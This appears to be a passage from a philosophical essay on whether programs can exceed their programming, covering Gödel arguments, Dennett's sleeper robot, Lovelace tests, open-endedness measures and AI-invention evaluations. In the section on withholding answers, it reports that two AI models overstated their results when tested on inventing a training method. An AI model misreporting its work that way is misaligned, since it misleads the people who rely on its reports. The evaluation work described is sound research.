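3. A program does not build itself. People supply its goals, its rules and its hardware, and it can sit in storage indefinitely without harm.
4. An opportunity exists only for something that has goals.
5. So a program cannot discover a new opportunity. It can only recombine possibilities that its designer included, at least implicitly.
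6. So no program can be a true agent, and no evolving population of programs can be open-ended.

Agency here is a modest property that even a bacterium swimming towards food has. Roli and colleagues say that their use of the word "choice" implies no awareness.

Roli and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with a robot that has to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving about at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, or it might push the block to the left or tip it over. It has no way to determine which of these discoveries will help, and opening the coconut may take several steps with no visible progress until the last. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck, unless someone had programmed the solution.

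This is a fair picture of a search without useful intermediate scores. In Avida, none of the 50 populations evolved the hardest logic function when only that function was rewarded. But the robot in the example already has a goal, so it can't be failing for lack of one. A crow with a nut and a stone has much the same problem. If the crow does better, that may be because it knows, from evolution and experience, which properties of objects tend to matter, and a robot can learn this too. Roli and colleagues would answer that a use the robot can infer from what it has learned is not really new, but by that standard many of the crow's discoveries would not be new either.

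The word "implicitly" causes a similar problem. Roli and colleagues say that Avida's organisms could exploit new foods only because the designers had made those things potential foods, and that even unexpected predators and parasites stayed within the original premises. A critic can say this about anything a program does, so no experiment could count against it. The word has the same ambiguity as Arthur Samuel's "put in". The stagnation of simulated worlds fits their argument, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as environments with too little to exploit.

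Roli and colleagues also claim that mathematical discovery goes beyond algorithms. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through a series of dark rooms, finding the light switch in each. They write that every step from one room to the next is an insight, not a deduction. OpenAI's Astra model has since weakened this claim by proving that non-sofic groups exist, one of the results listed in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Either that problem needed no insight or a program can have insight. Jaeger had already listed long proofs among the tasks at which algorithms beat people, arguing that such tasks are well defined. His position is reasonable, but it means that mathematics can't be used as an example of something programs cannot do.

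*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also claims that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that a language model's weights are such a history. So were the coefficients in Samuel's checkers program, which could answer the same position differently after more practice. These examples refute the claim as stated, though neither program has anything at stake in how well it performs.

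The strongest part of the case is that organisms make themselves, but Jaeger concedes that software can emulate this process. John von Neumann worked out self-producing patterns in cellular automata decades ago, and in some later systems the operations can redefine the program's own rules. Roli and colleagues also accept that researchers have programmed the theorist Robert Rosen's diagram of the organisation of a living thing. They add Rosen's result that no single model can capture everything such a system might do. Researchers can always extend the model to cover a new behaviour, but the extensions never end. This seems more a reason to build programs that keep extending their models than a limit on programs.

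Jaeger answers that a simulated cell would still exist only as symbols. People would have to supply any sensors and motors that connected it to the world, whereas a real cell makes its own. This difference separates organisms from every existing AI system. But a robot that gathered its own materials, made its own parts and repaired itself would be like an organism in this respect, even if a computer controlled it. Jaeger thinks building one would take materials and designs that nobody has, and he expects any artificial general intelligence to come out of a biological laboratory. He may be right, but the lack of such materials and designs would limit present machines, not algorithms as such.

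### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used mathematics to argue that the human mind can do something no machine can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives his reasoning roughly as follows.

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works like a formal system, which derives theorems from fixed axioms by fixed rules.
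2. Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, there is a true sentence that it cannot prove. In effect, the sentence states that the system cannot prove it.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a new sentence that it cannot prove.

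Alan Turing had already answered this argument in his 1950 paper, where he called it the mathematical objection. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He added that someone who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once, since another machine might be able to answer the question that the first could not.

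The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later made up a sentence to show that people have similar limits: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, though anyone else can see it is true. Nobody would conclude that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

The third step has a more serious fault. A system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, so a person who claims to see that the sentence is true must first know that the system is consistent. If people are formal systems, the argument can separate them from machines only if they are consistent and know it. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves only by mistake and back down when they notice. This fairly describes sensible people, but it doesn't show that their beliefs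 contain no hidden contradiction.

Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, thinks the debate about human consistency misses the main difficulty, which is whether people can always tell that some other system is consistent. They can for simple arithmetic, but doing it for every system would take miraculous powers. Suppose someone takes a simple system of arithmetic and adds Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, the system can check a counterexample and will contradict its new axiom. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Anyone who could always recognise consistency could therefore settle the conjecture just by looking at the system, and could settle any other claim that every number passes some mechanical test in the same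 way.

The physicist Roger Penrose offered a version in 1994 that avoids examining arbitrary systems. Suppose that some system F captures all of Penrose's mathematical reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound, and it must remain sound when we add the assumption that Penrose is F. He can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true, though the system cannot prove it. This contradicts the assumption that he is that system, so he concludes that no system captures his reasoning.

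This argument depends entirely on Penrose knowing that he is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction may not come from F. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which had a flaw that nobody exposed until 1890. Penrose answered that such errors are correctable and that only conclusions mathematicians find "unassailably" true need to be sound. McDermott found this too vague to help, and it is hard to see how a mathematician in 1885 could have used it to tell whether Kempe's conclusion qualified.

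Raatikainen accepts that Gödel's theorems rule out one narrow view of the mind, that people are equivalent to a particular known system and also know, with mathematical certainty, both that they are equivalent to it and that it is consistent. People could still be machines whose program nobody has identified or can prove consistent. An evolved mind would probably be such a machine, since natural selection leaves no description of the programs it produces. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

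### The robot and the sleeper

The Gödel argument concerns what people can prove, so it does not address Jaeger's claim that a program cannot have goals of its own because its goals come from outside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged this kind of claim in the 1980s with a story about a robot.

Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. A fixed shelter couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger, and compete and sometimes ally with the robots of other sleepers. Because you will be unconscious, it has to make its own plans, some of which might last a century. It could also go badly wrong,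 and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission.

Samuel would have said that the robot's intentions were all yours or derived from yours. Dennett replies that human intentions are derived in the same way. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines that evolved to preserve their genes. If the robot's aims are not real because it exists to protect a sleeper, then human aims are not real either, because people exist to protect genes. Dennett concludes that human aims are both real and derived, and that a robot's could be too.

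Dennett also denies that we can tell what a device is for just by looking inside it. The coin detector in an American drinks machine accepts quarters. If someone moves it to Panama, it will accept the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size, weight and metal. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but once its new owner relies on it to detect quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Dennett holds that the same is true of human thoughts, so sometimes there is no fact about exactly what a person means. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because people seem to know directly what they mean.

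Jaeger's account suggests a different objection, which does not depend on introspection. The origin of an aim may not matter. A bacterium's goal of staying alive belongs to it because of how it is organised now, whatever history produced it, and if it fails, it ceases to exist. The robot could fail completely by losing the sleeper in the first year and still work perfectly. This objection is good because it explains why success matters to the bacterium without denying that the bacterium evolved. But it does not permanently exclude the robot, which cannot protect anybody for four centuries unless it also maintains itself. The more of its own upkeep it does, the more it resembles the bacterium.

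Dennett also points out that people's interests, as they see them, can diverge from what would spread their genes. Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, and people now use contraception to satisfy the desire without having any. An evolved system's aim can therefore differ from the criterion by which it was selected.

The same thing can happen in a genetic algorithm. Suppose the fitness function rewards simulated robots for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always at the eastern end. A robot that works its way east will get a perfect score. If the designer then moves the exit to the west, the robot will still find ways around obstacles to go east, even though the fitness function rewarded it for reaching the exit.

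That gives the robot an aim of its own in the sense that nobody chose it. This is a weak sense, because the robot is no better off if it goes east than if it doesn't. Jaeger's bacterium has an aim in a stronger sense. Anyone arguing that a program has acquired its own aims should say which sense they mean, because selection produces the weak kind quite easily.

### From novelty to mind

If a program had aims in the fuller sense, we could reasonably ask whether it also had experiences, and whether people owed it consideration for its own sake. The other four ways of exceeding one's programming give much less reason to ask. Whether a result is unforeseen depends partly on the observer. NASA's antenna did better than the contractor's, and Thompson's circuit held information that he lacked, but nobody supposes that either feels anything. Natural evolution has been inventive for billions of years,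 apparently without being conscious itself. Consciousness doesn't require any of the four either, since a newborn baby can be in pain without inventing anything or surprising anyone.

Whether they are relevant at all depends on the theory of mind.

Functionalists think that mental states are defined by how they respond to events, affect one another and lead to behaviour. On this view, a program's origin makes no difference, so if an evolved program and a handwritten one are identical, either both are conscious or neither is. An impressive result could matter only as evidence of the abilities behind it, such as a capacity to monitor one's own states. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1997), Dennett says that the best reason to believe robots might become conscious is that people are conscious and are "a sort of robot ourselves". This supports the possibility of conscious machines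 but gives no reason to think that any particular evolved program is conscious.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. An evolved program might have this arrangement and do nothing original with it, or might produce endless novelty without it.

Penrose would care most about whether a machine could exceed an algorithm. He believes that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce, probably quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. A genetic algorithm on an ordinary computer is still an algorithm, so it wouldn't satisfy him however surprising or inventive its results were. His theory has few supporters among the critics that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. One critic doubts that quantum effects could influence nerve cells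 in something as warm and soft as a brain. Chalmers asks why quantum processes should produce experience any more than computation does, a good question to which Penrose has no clear answer.

Jaeger cares about whether a system makes and maintains itself. He thinks algorithms lack the agency that cognition requires and so cannot become conscious as humans are. Endless novelty from a program in a data centre would not change his mind. Self-maintenance would not be enough to show consciousness either, because he thinks bacteria have agency but not cognition.

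Theories of moral status divide in a similar way. If moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, as many philosophers believe, originality is irrelevant. If it depends on having interests, or on being able to set goals and act for reasons, having aims of one's own is relevant, but the robot that always goes east would not qualify. A program would not gain moral status under any of these theories by outperforming its designer.

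Unforeseen results bear indirectly on the question. Someone who writes a program by hand usually has a fair idea of what is in it, but Thompson had much less idea of what was in his evolved circuit. If an evolved program had the features that one of these theories requires, its designer might not know. "I didn't build that in" is therefore weaker evidence about an evolved program than about a hand-written one. To find out, someone would have to decide what to look for and then examine the finished program.

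## What would count as evidence either way?

People who disagree about whether a program has exceeded its programming often agree about what the program did, so more examples will not settle the dispute unless both sides agree beforehand on what a success or failure would mean. Researchers have proposed tests of originality, which examine a single result, and tests of open-ended evolution, which follow a population over time.

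### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected that Alan Turing's typed-conversation test encourages programmers to build tricksters. They based their alternative on Ada Lovelace's remark about originating things. Suppose that a person H designs a machine A. The machine passes if all three of these statements are true:

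1. A produces an output o.
2. A produced o by a process that it can repeat, not through a hardware fault.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

Turing's surprise at his voltages would not count as evidence, because he could explain it as soon as he found his mistake. Marks makes this distinction in *Machines with Minds?* (2022).

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that nothing can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. Even if the machine had learned from data, its designer could work out which data had led to the result.

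Whether this is right depends on what counts as an explanation. Adrian Thompson could explain how his genetic algorithm produced the tone circuit, because he knew how it bred and scored the strings. If that is enough, the algorithm fails, and so does every other program whose designer understands its basic loop. But suppose the machine is the circuit itself, and its output is the steady 5 volts it gives for one of the tones. The circuit does this reliably and Thompson could not say exactly how, so it passes, although few people would call it creative for telling two tones apart. The test is therefore either too hard or too easy, depending on what "explain" means.

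In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Selmer Bringsjord accepted that neural networks are black boxes even to their developers, which seems to satisfy the requirement about explanation. He still ruled out AlphaGo, because perfect play at Go is easy to define and a simple algorithm could find it with enough time. He said a good novel would be different, because nobody has an algorithm for writing one.

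In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he no longer made that concession. He required a remarkable product that earlier work had not anticipated, and designers who would swear they had "no clue how the machine is doing this". He said black boxes did not qualify because engineers had set up the learning process and knew what data went into it.

Bringsjord expected that no machine would ever pass his test with a full-length novel or with work at the frontiers of mathematics. He also said that a machine could not turn one sentence into a coherent 500-word story, which language models now do routinely. OpenAI's Astra model has since produced frontier mathematics, including a proof about non-sofic groups. Astra would still fail the 2022 version of the test if its engineers' knowledge of the training process counts as an explanation. But it would then fail whatever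 it proved, because engineers always know something about how they trained a model.

### Marks and the sacrificial dweebs

Robert Marks used the Lovelace Test to deny that the anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues show creativity. In *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!* (2018), he argued that the results may be surprising but follow directly from what the programmers wrote.

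In an example from his own work, Marks and a colleague simulated a square room in which predators called bullies chased prey called dweebs. They used an evolutionary search to find rules of behaviour that would keep the last dweeb alive as long as possible. In the winning strategy, one dweeb led all the bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies killed it, the survivors scattered, and eventually another dweeb took over the role. Marks says that this was a complete surprise and that nothing in the code explicitly called for sacrifice. He still fails the program because the strategy was among the millions he had told it to search.

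He dismisses the simulated six-legged robot that walked on its elbows for the same reason. He would have been impressed if it had learned to jump a chasm as wide as its body was long, without any programming for jumping. The dweebs would also have passed if they had started killing bullies, but he says this will never happen because the code does not give them that ability.

Marks's examples change the test from whether the designer can explain the result to whether the behaviour lies outside what the code was written to do. If "outside" means that the code does not permit the behaviour, no program can ever pass, so a failure is not evidence of anything. If it means that the programmer had not thought of the behaviour, some programs have already passed. The students' noughts-and-crosses program, for example, crashed its opponents, though they had not included crashing among its strategies.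 Marks could reply that their code allowed it, but then no program could pass his test.

His objection does support the narrower conclusion that a surprising winner does not show that a search has enlarged its own search space, so the dweebs are no evidence of unending novelty. They are better evidence that the search added information. Marks needed it because he knew which rules the program could try, but not which would keep the swarm alive longest.

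Marks also describes some achievable successes. He says AlphaGo would pass if it could beat all comers at the board game Parcheesi without additional programming, or engage in trash talk. A modern language model can discuss many games and insult an opponent, although nobody wrote separate code for each ability. Whether this meets his standard depends on whether training counts as programming, which he would have to specify before the test.

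### A test with a human judge

In Riedl's alternative, Lovelace 2.0, a human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and conditions it must meet. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee can veto any request that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the work is of the right type and meets the conditions, regardless of what the designer can explain. The work does not have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage.

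To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one condition and adds another in each round until the machine fails. The score is

score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_h)/h

where h is the number of evaluators and n is the round in which the machine first fails for each of them. If it fails three evaluators in rounds 4, 6 and 8, it scores 6. Riedl calls this the average number of challenges passed, but that number is actually 5, because n includes the failed round.

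In 2014 Riedl could say that no story generator was able to pass. Language models now meet requests like his easily. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes doing no worse than an average person as compelling evidence of intelligence. Such a performance is much weaker evidence of originality, because a model can satisfy every condition by combining familiar plots. The test also has no passing score, so it can rank two machines but cannot show that either has exceeded its programming.

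### Counting what survives

Lovelace tests are of little use for a world like Tierra, where the question is whether new things will keep appearing. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics for this purpose. The method, as Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, describe it, begins by choosing a kind of component to follow, such as genotypes or families of species. Each component has a counter that rises by one for every time step in which it exists. A component that lasts has probably been useful. The counters give four figures:

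- diversity: D = the number of components present
- total activity: A = the sum of their counters
- mean activity: A/D
- new activity: the sum of the counters between two limits, a₀ and a₁, divided by D

The limits pick out components old enough to have proved useful but still fairly new. Suppose a world contains three genotypes, which have existed for 2, 5 and 11 steps, and the limits are 4 and 6. Diversity is 3, total activity is 18 and mean activity is 6. Only the genotype with a counter of 5 falls between the limits, so new activity is 5/3, or about 1.7.

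Some components last through luck. To account for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside a simulated world. The shadow has the same mutation rates, and a creature is born or dies in it whenever one does in the simulated world, but the program chooses at random which creature in the shadow reproduces or dies. No genotype can persist in the shadow by being well adapted, so any activity above the shadow's level is evidence of adaptation.

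A system's evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays positive and total activity keeps growing. Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, a world designed by John Holland in which creatures fight, trade and mate. Its diversity levelled off at every setting they tried, so it never met this standard. They did find unbounded evolution in two catalogues of fossils, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals.

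The comparison somewhat favours the fossils. Bedau and colleagues did not compare the fossil data with a shadow, because they assumed that any family common enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledge that more fossils are available from recent periods, which could make diversity appear to have grown faster than it did.

Their formal definition of "unbounded" is also stricter than it sounds. The highest value reached so far, divided by the time elapsed, must approach a number greater than zero as time goes to infinity. If a world's diversity grew forever in proportion to the square root of time, it would still count as bounded, because this ratio would shrink towards zero.

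### Does Geb pass?

Channon reports in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) that his simulated world, Geb, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass a test for unbounded evolution. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid with at most one creature per square. A creature's genes contain rules for growing a neural network, which controls when it turns, moves, mates or kills. Geb has no fitness function. Channon used parts of the growth rules as the test's components, and counted only rules that a creature could use.

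His main example ran for 6 million time steps and included over 580 million births. Diversity levelled off, as he expected, because 400 squares leave little room for more than a couple of species. But mean activity kept rising much faster than in the shadow, and new activity remained positive. Seventeen of his 20 runs gave similar results. In two others the population nearly died out, and in the last a mutation that stopped creatures from reproducing apparently spread.

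Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test. His main concern was that, after millions of steps of random selection, a shadow drifts so far from the population it is supposed to mirror that it no longer shows what chance would do to the real creatures. He corrected for this, and Geb passed again. Stout and Spector tried to make deliberately unlifelike systems pass the modified test and failed, which is a good reason to take Geb's result seriously.

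Even so, the result shows only that new rules kept becoming established during the run, not that they did anything interesting. Channon could explain the first dominant species, whose members turned in circles while trying to mate and kill, and some "rebels" that learned to face them and attack. Later creatures were so hard to analyse that he could say little except that they differed from earlier ones. Mean activity also rises when old rules just survive, as many human genes have survived from ancestors shared with flies.

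Researchers must also choose components in advance, and Packard and colleagues observe that statistics about one kind of thing may miss a different kind that appears later. Bedau and colleagues think a major innovation would usually leave some trace, just as the origin of animals would show up in a count of cell types. However, López-Díaz and colleagues object that the counters also miss changes in what a component does. When feathers became useful for flight, a counter for feathers would have kept rising by one per step.

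### Separating kinds of change

The MODES toolbox, which Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues published in 2019, replaces a single verdict with four measurements. It first removes short-lived mutants by keeping only those creatures that still have descendants after a set period. It then measures:

- *change*: how many of the remaining types were absent at the previous check
- *novelty*: how many had never appeared at any earlier check
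- *complexity*: how complex the most complex type is
- *ecology*: how varied the types living at the same time are

Measuring change, novelty and complexity separately makes it possible to say in which respect evolution has "stalled". If three strategies replace one another in an endless cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, the world keeps changing but soon stops producing anything new. If a world keeps producing new creatures that are all equally simple, novelty continues but complexity stays flat.

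The measurements are easier in some systems than others. In Avida, researchers can estimate complexity by disabling one instruction at a time to see which ones matter, but many systems have no equivalent. López-Díaz and colleagues say that some of the measures make sense only in Avida. A high score also describes only the period between the first and last checks.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in terms of an observer who studies a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products meet two conditions:

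- *novelty*: for any t and any later T, there is a T′ after T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T)
- *learnability*: for any t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

If a system's designs are novel, someone who studies only the first 10 may predict the 50th badly and the 100th even worse. If the designs are also learnable, someone who has studied 40 will predict the 50th better than someone who has studied 10.

The definition excludes an endless series of coin tosses, because studying more of them never makes the next one easier to predict. It also excludes a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, because later numbers are no harder to predict once the observer knows the rule. Hughes and colleagues say AlphaGo can meet the definition, although only within Go. Its play was new to human experts, but they could study it and improve their own.

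Because the definition depends on an observer, two people can reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. A beginner might be unable to learn anything from a system's products, while a powerful computer might soon learn everything about them. Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure also depends on the observer. This dependence is reasonable if the question is whether people will keep learning from a system, but the definition doesn't establish whether the products are useful or whether the system has aims. Both conditions apply to an endless sequence, so an observer who has seen only part of it can conclude that the system has been open-ended so far, but not that it always will be.

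### Withholding the answer

When a language model produces a good idea, it may have learned the idea, or something close to it, from its training data. One way to rule this out is to give the model a problem whose solution was not in the data.

The research group Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. This is evidence against those two models matching human inventors on that task, but not against machine invention in general, because a small gain can still come from a new idea.

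Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better but did not fully solve the task. Their results cannot show whether they could have invented the method, but they suggest that part of the difficulty was making it work. The first two models' low scores may therefore reflect poor execution as well as a lack of ideas. The newer models' knowledge of the method also shows how quickly such a test can become outdated, since a published answer soon enters training data.

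Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious version, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence that a model could go beyond the knowledge in its training data, but failure would be harder to interpret because too little text from before 1911 might survive to train a capable model.

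The wording of the question would matter too. Asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time would give away the central idea. Even asking for a new theory of gravity would narrow the model's search, as Georgiev and colleagues' hint about the size of a Nikodym set gave AlphaEvolve a target. A fair test would require recording every prompt and correction and searching the training data for later material.

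Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, proposes a related test for general intelligence. As Mind Matters (2025) explains, the machine receives some knowledge it can already use and some information it has not yet learned to use. The tester then checks whether it can derive new insights from what it has. This would allow smaller and more frequent tests than asking a machine to rediscover relativity, but the tester would still have to show that the machine had not learned to use the information earlier.

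### What a finite run can show

No finite run can prove endless novelty. Geb was still producing new activity when Channon stopped it after 6 million steps, but it could have stagnated soon afterwards. A plateau does not prove that further novelty is impossible either. Anyone who had stopped Tierra while small creatures still dominated would have missed the much larger ones that followed. A closed, finite machine must provably repeat itself eventually, but this rarely helps because the repetition may come far too late for an experimenter to see.

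Experiments can still make one side's view more plausible. Before a run, believers and sceptics could agree on what to measure and predict what would happen with ten times as much time or space. The sceptics' position would weaken if useful novelty kept pace with the increase in many different worlds, and the believers' position would weaken if novelty stalled at about the same point in every world, however much the world grew. Researchers could also remove one mechanism at a time, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. López-Díaz and colleagues argue that classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became so, but such experiments could help to explain it.

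The table lists evidence for and against each of the five readings in a particular case. None of it would be conclusive alone.

| Reading | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen results | The designer records predictions before the run, and the result falls outside them. | The designer or another expert predicts the result from the code. |
| Better performance than the designer's | The design beats the designer's best effort on new tests, with the same requirements and comparable resources. | The designer matches it, or its advantage disappears on new tests. |
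| Added information | The design uses a fact or method that the designer did not know and that a search of the code and training data does not find. | Someone finds the solution already written in the encoding, fitness function, prompts or training data. |
| Aims of its own | The program keeps pursuing a goal that nobody chose, even at the expense of its score, and its own survival depends on success. | Its behaviour serves only the goal that people gave it, and it loses nothing by failing. |
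| Unending novelty | New and learnable kinds of thing keep appearing, without slowing down, as researchers extend the run and enlarge the world. | Novelty levels off in run after run, however much time, space and variety researchers add. |
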